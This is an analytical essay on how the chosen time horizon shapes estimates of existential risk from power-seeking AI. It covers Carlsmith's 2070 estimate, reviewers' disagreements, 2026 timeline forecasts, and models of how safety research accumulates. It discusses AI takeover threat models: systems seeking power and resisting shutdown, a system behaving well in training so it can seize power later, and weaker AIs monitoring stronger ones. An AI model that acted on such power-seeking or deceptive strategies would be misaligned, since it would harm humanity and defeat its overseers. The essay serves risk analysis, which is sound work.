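# How the chosen time horizon changes estimates of existential risk from power-seeking AI

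## The 2070 estimate and why it has a date

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that people build AI systems they cannot control, that some of those systems gain power nobody meant them to have, and that humanity permanently loses its say over the future as a result. The usual argument for taking this seriously is that money, computing power and freedom from interference tend to help a capable agent whatever its goal, so agents with very different goals may all have reason to acquire these things and to resist anyone who tries to take them away.

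In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. The result was about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk.

The machines in question are what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system has three properties:

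- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

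AlphaGo plans its moves but models only the game of Go, so it fails the third test. Writing a business plan on request is not enough for a language model to pass the second test, because it may not be choosing its words to advance any objective. The bar is lower than "superintelligence" or even "human-level AI". Carlsmith erred towards including weaker systems, some of which might not pose much of a threat even in large numbers, and he warned readers to bear that in mind when assigning probabilities.

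An existential catastrophe, in a definition that follows the philosopher Toby Ord, is an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and on most views so would a future in which people survive but can never again decide anything important. The second outcome is enough for Carlsmith's argument.

### The six premises

The table below states each premise in plain words, with the credence (subjective probability) that Carlsmith gave it in April 2021. The last column shows the running product of these credences. "By 2070" applies to every row.

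| By 2070: | Credence, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
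| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, with high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total). | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence after the first is conditional on every row above it being true. The 40% in the fifth row therefore applies only to a world where misaligned systems (systems that behave in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives) have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The overall chance that AI disempowers humanity is much lower. Conditioning also makes it valid to multiply the six probabilities. Multiplying stand-alone probabilities would work only if the premises were independent, and they aren't. For example, expensive failures become considerably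 more likely if safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look fine.

The 65% estimate for feasibility was a 2021 forecast of AI progress, based partly on other Open Philanthropy research. That research included a model by Ajeya Cotra whose estimate for "transformative" AI by 2070 was above 65%. The estimate for incentives was 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for much of the work people want from AI. The other 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do that work instead.

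Carlsmith found the third premise harder to judge. Machine learning selects for systems that do well on some measure, but it doesn't give developers direct control over the systems' goals. He therefore thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never wrongly seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets. Testing will catch many problems before release, and fear of liability or regulation makes developers less tempted to deploy a visibly risky system. He gave the premise a probability of 40%.

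The probability rises to 65% for the fourth premise because, if the second and third are true, somebody is probably building dangerous systems that look good enough to use, and less careful developers put pressure on everyone else. Carlsmith did expect smaller accidents to give warning first, though. The probability falls back to 40% for the fifth premise because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of everything, and governments and companies might well act effectively before it went that far.

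Carlsmith acknowledged that these estimates are imprecise. Deliberately low values for all six premises gave a result of about 0.1%, and deliberately high values gave about 40%. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Adding premises also has a known tendency to lower the product, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. As a check, he recast the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got roughly 5%, though he conceded that someone already used to the six-premise version would find it hard to reach a very different result.

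The 5.1% is also strictly a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to. Carlsmith thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

### What has to happen before the date

The 2070 date applies to every premise in Carlsmith's argument, including the final catastrophe. It is easy to misread as a deadline for the technology alone, because Carlsmith discusses it most directly in a section on timelines, where he considers only whether APS systems become feasible before 2070. For the argument to hold, people must also have built and deployed the systems by that year, the systems must have sought power, and humanity must have permanently lost power. If APS systems became feasible in 2060 but did not finish disempowering humanity until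 2075, all six premises would eventually come true, but the 5% estimate would not include that scenario.

The year 2070 is a cutoff date, so an event must happen by then to count in the estimate. The 5% is an overall risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe by the cutoff date. It already accounts for uncertainty about when capable AI will arrive, including Carlsmith's 35% chance that APS systems will not be feasible by 2070.

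In the forum discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), one commenter pointed out that a 5% risk by 2070 implies 95% confidence that no such disaster happens before then, and thought that far too confident. Carlsmith's reply restated the claim at issue as an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI "before 2070". The 95% covers only the half-century to 2070, so it is a weaker claim than 95% confidence that humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI unharmed.

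A probability of this kind is incomplete without a date. A healthy forty-year-old's chance of dying is tiny before next weekend, large before the age of ninety, and 100% if there is no time limit. Unlike death, an AI catastrophe may never happen, so its probability need not approach 100% as the date moves later. But it cannot fall, and Carlsmith noted that later dates would raise his own estimate.

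Estimates of AI risk nevertheless often appear side by side with their dates ignored or missing. In the same discussion, Carlsmith listed the public estimates that first came to mind: Ord's 10% by 2100, a median of 5% with no target date from a 2017 survey of experts, and 5% by 2100 from a 2008 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The two 5% figures measure different things, since the 2017 figure covers all of future time, while the 2008 figure stops at 2100 and counts only extinction. The respondents to the two surveys could therefore hold quite different views about how dangerous this century is.

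### Why 2070

Carlsmith chose 2070 less for forecasting reasons than to keep "vividly in mind" that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. A date within a lifetime makes the claims personal, while readers could easily have treated a 2021 report about the year 2300 as a thought experiment.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't single out 2070 as a year when danger peaks or ends. He says the main arguments don't require anyone to develop the relevant systems within any particular period. The incentive to seek power, the difficulty of controlling what a trained system aims at and the pressure to deploy too early would all still be worth worrying about if APS systems first became feasible in 2120. He allows that timing matters in one way, because today's systems and conditions are better evidence about AI that arrives soon than about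 AI that arrives much later.

The date also limits how reassuring a false premise would be. Carlsmith wrote that if he learned that one of the premises was false, he would feel a lot less worried, "at least for the next half-century".

### The 2022 revision and later figures

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The cutoff date stayed at 2070. The note does not give new credences for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which credences changed.

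Carlsmith explained the change a year later in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). His estimates of 5% for the overall risk and 65% for the arrival of APS systems implied that, if such systems arrived, he would be about 92% sure that things would turn out all right. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that. New evidence may have played some part, but he notes that a consistent forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that their own estimate will later double, and his had more than doubled soon after publication. He prefers the explanation that his first estimate was wrong. The revision was therefore mainly a change of mind about the danger, with the horizon unchanged.

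Later restatements treat the date more loosely. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced an abridgement less than half as long as the original. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) published the abridgement as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, and its premises still included the date. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the six-step argument directly from the chapter and introduces it with the words "by 2070". Thorstad lists two changes to Carlsmith's version, adding descriptive labels to the premises and removing the conditional form, neither of which affects the date.

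The headline probability in the abridgement uses Carlsmith's lifetime as its horizon instead of 2070. He concludes that the chance he lives to see humanity permanently and involuntarily disempowered by AI is greater than 10%. He picked 2070 because he expected to be alive to see it, so for him the two horizons may be nearly the same. But a lifetime ends at an unknown time, and a reader twenty years younger who made the same claim about their own lifetime would be covering a longer period. The estimate also leaves out the sixth premise, the step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe, though at 95% that step hardly changes the number.

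In November 2025, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He no longer gave a year, and he did not limit the claim to his own lifetime. The new figure therefore does not show that his estimate had risen further or held steady. His estimate for 2070 was already above 10% in 2022, and a probability with no cutoff cannot be lower than the probability of the same event by a fixed year. He would have had to say "double-digit" in 2025 even if his estimate for the period up to 2070 had not changed, and he could have said it even if that estimate had fallen slightly.

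## Separating when capable AI arrives from how dangerous it is

Two people can both put the risk by 2070 at 5% and agree about very little. One may be certain that APS systems are coming and think them mostly manageable. The other may doubt that anyone will learn to build them in time, but expect disaster if somebody does. Carlsmith's premises make it easy to tell these two people apart, because only the first premise is about arrival. The other five are about what happens once APS systems are feasible. His overall risk is therefore a product of two factors:

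overall risk by 2070 = P(APS systems feasible by 2070) × P(catastrophe by 2070, given that they are)

The second factor is the conditional risk, which is the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. Dividing Carlsmith's 5.1% by his 65% for the first premise gives 7.9%, as does multiplying his last five credences. So in 2021 he put the conditional risk at about one in thirteen. That implies about 92% confidence in a good outcome if APS systems became feasible, which later struck him as too calm.

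A complete formula would have a second term for catastrophes in worlds where APS systems are still not feasible by 2070. That term is zero under the six premises. Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two for other routes to disaster covers some such cases, such as weaker systems that seek power anyway. But he called the allowance especially unprincipled, and it is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

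### How far timelines can move the estimate

Carlsmith spent little of his report on timelines (forecasts of when capable AI will arrive), and he encouraged readers with different forecasts to substitute their own. If the risk conditional on arrival stays at 7.9%, every ten percentage points added to the probability of arrival add about 0.8 percentage points to the overall risk.

Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat lower than his 65% probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but thought anything under about 10% "weirdly confident". If the later premises stay fixed, a 10% probability gives an overall risk of 0.8%, and even lower probabilities bring the risk closer to zero. Certainty that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 gives 7.9%, which is 1.54 times Carlsmith's figure (1 divided by 0.65) and the highest estimate that a change in timelines alone can produce.

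In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% without giving new credences. A change of timelines alone would have raised it from 5.1% to 7.9% at most, so he must have become more worried about at least one of the later premises. The risk conditional on capable AI arriving can't be lower than the overall risk, so his conditional estimate was also above 10%, whatever he then thought about arrival. If he still gave arrival a 65% chance, it was above 15%.

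A higher probability of arrival could by itself have raised Carlsmith's estimate above 10% only if the allowance for other routes is included. With the full two points added, the 2021 estimate was about 7.1%, and multiplying all of that by 1.54 gives 11%. But to pass 10% this way, Carlsmith would have had to raise his probability of arrival from 65% to more than 91% within thirteen months. His own later explanation also attributed the change to danger, not dates.

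### Which disagreements are about dates

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the draft and give their own probability for each premise. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers, with some later additions. The same division can be applied to each reviewer's estimates. The last column of the table shows what each reviewer's overall risk estimate would be if they kept their views about danger but used Carlsmith's 65% probability of arrival.

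| | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Overall risk by 2070 | Conditional risk | Overall risk with arrival at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.35% | 0.9% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 1.7% | 17% | 11% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% | 30% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | 77% | 90% | 59% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% | 0.00002% |

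In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gave the six premises probabilities of 30%, 80%, 15%, 50%, 30% and 75%. Their product is 0.405%, which matches the 0.4% he reported. Carlsmith's overall risk is almost thirteen times as high. The first premise, which covers when capable AI arrives, accounts for a factor of 2.2 in that gap, and the later premises account for a factor of 5.9. The largest difference is over the third premise (that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look fine), to which Garfinkel gave 15% and Carlsmith 40%. Garfinkel called this the most important point of disagreement.

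Garfinkel's reasons do not depend on when capable AI arrives. He argued that if people consistently penalise a system in training for anything coercive or violent, it would take an enormous failure of generalisation for that system to end up trying to conquer the world. To turn a helpful assistant into a competent conqueror, he said, training would have to pass through clumsy, visible attempts at conquest, and people would have to keep rewarding them. Engineers have to work hard to stop planes from crashing, but nobody has to work hard to stop trousers from exploding, and Garfinkel thought it an open question which is the better comparison for AI. Carlsmith replied that he worried less about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about good behaviour with bad reasoning behind it. For example, a system might behave well throughout training because it had worked out that seizing power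 would be easier later.

Lifland, a forecaster, gave the same 65% probability as Carlsmith for the arrival of capable AI, but his overall risk estimate was 30%, nearly six times Carlsmith's. The whole difference comes from how dangerous each thought such AI would be. Lifland thought Carlsmith's way of breaking up the problem led people to ask whether one particular system would disempower humanity. In his view, the harder task is to reach a state where none of the many people able to deploy such a system will do so.

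The philosopher David Wallace is the reverse case. He reported an overall risk of about 2% (the 1.7% in the table is the product of his probabilities for the first five premises, since he left the sixth blank). This is lower than Carlsmith's 5% because Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. His risk conditional on feasibility was about 17%, more than double Carlsmith's. He was slightly more hopeful than Carlsmith about the third premise, giving it 30%, but if it was true, he thought expensive failures were almost certain and 75% likely to end in disempowerment.

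Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would arrive, and his later restatement of the argument kept its date. His very low overall estimate comes from the later premises, especially the third, which he put at 0.1%, and the fifth, which he put at 0.5%. Rohin Shah, who summarised the report in the Alignment Newsletter (2021), got 3% using his own numbers, then thought 4% was more accurate. He attributed the difference from Carlsmith mainly to being more optimistic about possible remedies.

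### Soares and the case for short timelines

Of the reviewers' estimates, Nate Soares's seems, at first, to depend most on arrival dates. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he used the three-premise version of the argument. He gave 85% to the systems arriving by 2070 and 95% to each of the other two premises, for a 77% chance of catastrophe by that date. He added that most of the remaining chance of survival came from having more time than he expected. This matches his estimates, since 15 of the remaining 23 percentage points come from the systems not arriving by 2070, and only about 8 from the systems arriving and things going well enough.

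He gave several reasons for expecting AI soon. He thought AI had advanced further between 1970 and 2021 than it still had to go. Fifteen years earlier, sceptics could name specific things that machines couldn't do, such as recognising images, playing Go or writing simple programs, and machines had since done nearly all of them. When he asked in 2021 what machines still couldn't do, people gave vague answers. He thought Cotra's model, one of the sources for Carlsmith's 65%, was conservative, because human-level intelligence might need less computing power than a human brain and because half a century leaves a lot of time for new ideas. He also predicted a great deal of AI progress once he had adjusted his expectations so that it was faster than he expected about as often as it was slower.

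Carlsmith was sympathetic but less sure. He replied that some task might turn out to be very hard, just as researchers may still be less than halfway to emulating a human brain in software after fifty years of impressive neuroscience. He also doubted that the lack of named hurdles meant much, since people may not understand general intelligence well enough to recognise the hurdles.

Differences over timing explain little of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's risk estimates. If Carlsmith had adopted Soares's 85% probability that capable AI arrives within the time horizon, his overall risk estimate would have risen from 5.1% to 6.7%. If Soares had adopted Carlsmith's 65%, his estimate would still have been 59%. They disagree mainly about whether civilisation would cope with these systems once it had them.

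Soares also complicates the comparison by declining to use the APS definition. He had in mind systems that can reason long and deeply enough to develop truly dangerous technologies, such as self-replicating nanomachines. Changing the milestone changes both factors. If Carlsmith had chosen a more demanding milestone, given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, and thought no catastrophe could happen without it, his overall risk would still have been 5.1%, but his conditional risk would have been 10.3% instead of 7.9%. The overall figure is therefore less sensitive to definitions than either factor is, and a conditional risk is hard to interpret without knowing which milestone it is conditional on.

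### Forecasts of arrival in 2026

The public forecasts Carlsmith cited when he settled on 65% varied considerably. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, was 2038 for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence. AI experts surveyed in 2017 gave at least a 30% or a 50% chance, depending on the wording of the question, that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. When asked instead about the full automation of labour by the same year, they gave 3% or 10%. Carlsmith thought these survey numbers deserved little weight.

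Forecasts made in 2026 put capable AI years away rather than decades. Two sources update their forecasts often: Metaculus, where about 1,900 people have forecast the arrival of "general AI", and the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave forecasts in April, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised them sharply in November. Each forecast is for a different milestone, and none is for the arrival of an APS system.

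| Milestone | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | A less demanding version of the general AI question | Median September 2027 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | A single software system that passes several tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine | Median November 2030; middle half of the forecast from March 2028 to October 2036 |
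| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | Kokotajlo's median in April: mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

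Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus question, states that the judges and the system may exchange images and audio as well as text.

These dates can shift by years. In an earlier reading of Metaculus' general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was April 2030, and forecasters put only 1.7% on dates after 2199. By late February 2026 the median was April 2033, according to a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki, and later that year it was back to November 2030. Even the latest of these dates is more than 35 years before 2070.

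The AI Futures Project has kept shortening its timelines during 2026. In April Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because AI systems were completing longer coding tasks sooner than he had expected. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. At that point Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines on the team, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later the whole team thought one would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI progress.

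The main cause was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several ways of extending the trend, and most of the results fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods aren't independent, since several start from METR's figure. That figure is also uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by a true value anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The case for 2027 would be much weaker at the low end of that range. The final forecasts also depend partly on judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying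 how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the team's "all-things-considered" forecasts include adjustments to what its models produce.

The recent record gives little support to the view that all this is just the enthusiasm of people who think about AI all day. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

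Forecasters who predict the next year of AI progress well may still be wrong about when a distant milestone will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). But it noted that someone could expect the same rapid gains and still think human-level AI is far off, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to how close it is. This uncertainty about timing matters much less for a risk estimate with a 2070 cutoff than for one with a 2030 cutoff.

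### Has the first premise already come true?

The first premise requires only that APS systems become possible and affordable to build. It can be true even if nobody has built one and no AI has passed the tests in the Metaculus question. So APS systems could be feasible some time before forecasters agree that general AI has arrived.

Agentic planning is the easiest of the definition's three properties for the systems of late 2026 to meet. Carlsmith didn't require objectives to be long-term, constant, or active when the system had no task, and he counted AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, as an agentic planner. An AI agent that works through a software project step by step, checking its results against the user's request, clearly qualifies.

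Strategic awareness is harder to judge. Carlsmith's rough test was whether a system could answer certain questions about as well as a human could, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Current language models can discuss both at length. But he also required a system to use that understanding when it plans, and fluent answers don't establish that it does.

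The remaining condition is advanced capability. Beating the best humans at parts of a powerful task such as scientific research isn't enough, because Carlsmith also required a system to automate the task almost fully. If METR's estimate is right, AI already speeds up research at Anthropic a good deal, but a system can speed up researchers without being able to replace them. The AI Futures Project judges that the Superhuman AI Researcher has not arrived yet, which implies that companies would still rather keep their human researchers.

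The first premise may already be true on a generous reading. A strict reading requires something close to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which the people who follow the question most closely expect within about a year. Even if that forecast is two decades too early, APS systems would still arrive well before 2070. A long halt to AI development or an unnoticed obstacle could still make the premise false, but the combined probability of these seems well below the 35% that Carlsmith allowed in 2021.

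### What is left of the date

As the probability of arrival approaches 100%, overall risk and conditional risk converge. With arrival at 95% and Carlsmith's other credences unchanged, the overall risk is 7.5% and the conditional risk is 7.9%. This difference is far smaller than the swings he reported in his own estimate, which varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

The 2070 cutoff lowered risk estimates more in 2021 than it does now. Carlsmith's 5% estimate left about a 95% chance of no such catastrophe by 2070, and more than a third of that 95% came from the possibility that nobody would be able to build APS systems by then. For Garfinkel, the share was 70%. That possibility is now much less likely, so the low overall figures of 2021 are less reassuring to the extent that they depended on slow progress. The effect varies widely among the reviewers. If arrival were certain and their other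 credences stayed the same, Thorstad's estimate would hardly change, Garfinkel's would rise from 0.4% to 1.35%, and Wallace's would rise tenfold, from 1.7% to 17%, and overtake Carlsmith's.

The 2070 cutoff still limits how long the later premises have to come true. If APS systems become feasible around 2030, there are about forty years in which people might deploy them, lose control of them and fail to regain it. In 2021, an estimate of risk "by 2070" combined uncertainty about whether the technology would exist with uncertainty about what it would do. Such an estimate is now almost entirely about what happens in the four decades after the technology arrives.

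Replacing 65% with 100% also assumes that the 7.9% still applies. Carlsmith reached that figure in 2021 without knowing when APS systems would arrive, so it is in effect an average over every arrival date up to 2070. The late 2020s are at the very early end of that range, and the average is right for them only if APS systems are equally dangerous whenever they arrive.

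## How the arrival date changes the difficulty of alignment

An APS system that arrives in 2065 may be more or less dangerous than one that arrives in 2030. In the decades between, people might learn to build such systems safely, or they might lose some of the advantages they have now. Either change would make the conditional risk depend on the arrival date, so anyone who changes the date in an estimate has a reason to change the conditional risk too.

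Carlsmith's estimates already depend partly on the date. When he explained his 40% for the third premise, on the difficulty of building safe systems, he noted that "50 years is a long time to make progress" on controlling the systems' goals. Researchers get the full fifty years only if APS systems arrive near 2070, or if the ones that arrive early do nothing irreversible while researchers catch up. If APS systems become feasible in 2030, researchers will have had nine years by then.

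Carlsmith did not say how the 40% would vary with the arrival date. Suppose, for illustration, that it averages 60% for early arrival and 20% for late arrival, and that the two are equally likely. If his other credences stay the same, the conditional risk is 11.9% for early arrival and 4.0% for late arrival, and the average is still 7.9%. His credences in the fourth and fifth premises would probably also be higher for early arrival, since these premises depend partly on whether people react to warnings in time. If early arrival raised these credences from 65% to 75% and from 40% to 50%, its conditional risk would be 17.1%.

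So the 7.9% ceiling on Carlsmith's overall risk estimate under faster timelines alone holds only if we assume that the arrival date doesn't affect the danger.

### Why later arrival could be safer

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Carlsmith asks whether people will know how to do this by the time they can build APS systems. With most technologies, the safe version comes later than the first working one. For example, it is easier to build a plane that flies than one that flies reliably in bad weather. A later arrival date therefore helps only if safety research gains on capability research in the meantime. It may not, since developers can train larger models without understanding how the current ones work.

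Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its authors describe as rough, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They think it quite likely that the risk of an AI takeover is lower in the later scenarios, partly because the world would have eight or eighteen more years to advance mathematics, cybersecurity and other useful science, perhaps with help from AI at today's level.

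The difficulty of alignment also depends on how much money and how many people are available to work on it. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which has long supported AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If resources kept growing at that rate, they would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and six to fifty-six times as large in 2045. Eighteen years of steady growth is a strong assumption, and Forethought acknowledges that the movement could fizzle out or change its values.

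Forethought also expects that if AI arrives later, takeoff (the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing people) will be slower. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to manufacture more of them. Software is the fastest of these feedback loops and probably the first that AI can run by itself, so an early takeoff would be driven mostly by software and would be fast. Also, if each improvement is hard to make, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards.

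The speed of AI progress matters because many safeguards rely on weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones and help train them. These safeguards work less well if each generation is far more capable than the last. Carlsmith raised a related worry in 2021 that when capabilities rise quickly, people have less time to learn from failures and correct them, and a lead of only a few months may give a developer a much larger advantage over everyone else.

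A later arrival date also allows more of the small accidents that Carlsmith expected to serve as warnings, but only if people spend the extra years using systems capable enough to cause them. Forethought's 2035 scenario meets this condition because AI at today's level or better has had about a decade to spread through the economy, and governments and companies are used to it. Twenty years of stagnation followed by a sudden breakthrough would give people much less of this experience.

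### Models in which risk falls as safety work accumulates

Some authors have put the benefit of extra time into an equation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that every year of safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk:

chance of catastrophe if launched in year t = p₀ × (1 − g)ᵗ

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if developers launched superintelligence today, and g is the fraction of the remaining risk that alignment work removes each year. Twenty years of work would remove a third of the risk if g is 2%, almost two thirds if g is 5%, and 88% if g is 10%. So even a modest disagreement about g leads to a large one about how dangerous AI would be in 2060.

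Bostrom uses the equation to ask when launching superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people die of age and disease in the meantime. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it if all goes well. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, his formula gives a wait of almost nine years, by which time the risk is 32%. The safest choice would be to wait forever, because the risk from AI only falls in this simple version. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mentions that Bostrom had planned a second analysis, of the timing that minimises existential risk, but put it off and might never do it.

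*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers the survival of humanity as a whole. Binder assumes that the risk from deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI) falls exponentially over time, and weighs this against the risk that something else wipes out humanity during the wait. If deployment risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once deployment risk is down to about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

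Neither model is evidence that later arrival is safer, because both authors assume it. The models do help show how much depends on the rate, and whether a steady rate makes sense. Bostrom thinks it probably doesn't. In a more detailed version of his model, safety work makes moderate progress before AGI exists, since researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research, which produces what he calls a "safety windfall". Progress is very rapid for some weeks or months and still fast for about a year. It then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years, and finally becomes very slow.

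If that is right, a year of research before AGI arrives is worth much less than the year just after. Delaying AGI by a decade would add ten years of moderate progress without changing the large gain that follows its arrival.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the takeoff itself, month by month:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard) × e⁻ˢ

State hazard is the danger of using the current AI model, and step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger one. S, the stock of safety knowledge, reduces both hazards by the same proportion, for the current model and every later one.

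Gan fitted the model to two estimates by the AI Futures Project. The project puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if takeoff runs at full speed, which it expects to take eighteen months, and at about 40% if outside assessors limit the risk each company may take. Gan treats the second case as an extra year of safety work at the start of takeoff. On those figures, each month of research cuts all later hazard by 8.3%, and a year of research leaves 36% of it. In Bostrom's simple equation, where hazard falls by 5% a year, the same reduction takes twenty years.

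A related model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the same proportional cut to people whose initial risk estimates are lower. In this model, an extra year of safety work reduces a risk of 25% to 10.1%, 10% to 3.8%, and 5% to 1.9%.

These numbers rest on judgement because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The model gives some reason for caution about Forethought's growing resources, since Gan assumes diminishing returns. A company that puts twenty times as large a share of its computing power into safety learns only 2.7 times as fast. However, Gan's main scenario holds the productivity of research constant throughout takeoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes a version in which productivity depends on the capability of the available AI. If better AI makes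 safety research much more productive, the research that matters most can't happen until quite late, whatever the arrival year.

### Why later arrival could be no safer

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concludes that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Early arrival could therefore be safer overall if it makes takeoff slower.

The argument for that link is about computing power. A "compute overhang" exists when far more computing power is available than developers are using for advanced AI. If they then discover how to build a very capable system, they can scale it up or run many copies almost immediately. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it would be later, after further hardware improvements or a ban on large training runs. Bostrom has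 a similar concern that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, in a world that has had no chance to get used to weaker systems.

This seems to contradict Forethought's expectation that later arrival means slower takeoff. But takeoff speed depends on why AI is late, so a forecast of "2060" alone isn't enough to predict it. If nobody has found the right algorithm, computing power accumulates in the meantime, and takeoff could be very fast once someone finds it. If every improvement takes an enormous amount of computing power, developers will have little to spare when AI arrives, and takeoff will be slow.

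The arrival date also affects who builds advanced AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* suggests that today's leading companies may be unusually cautious, and that developers of advanced AI are easy to identify because they need so much computing power. Both could change over the coming decades. In an extreme case Bostrom describes, a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and by then no government could control it. Forethought adds that many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies. They would probably have less influence if a government ran the project or if China took the lead.

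Forethought's most convincing reason to doubt its own conclusion is that current methods may be unusually safe. Today's language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they gain a good understanding of human values before anyone trains them to act on it. It would be much harder to teach those values to a system trained only to win strategy games. AI that arrives soon will very likely come from current methods, but AI that arrives in 2060 might not. A change in methods could also set back safety research, because techniques developed over thirty years for one kind of system may not work on another.

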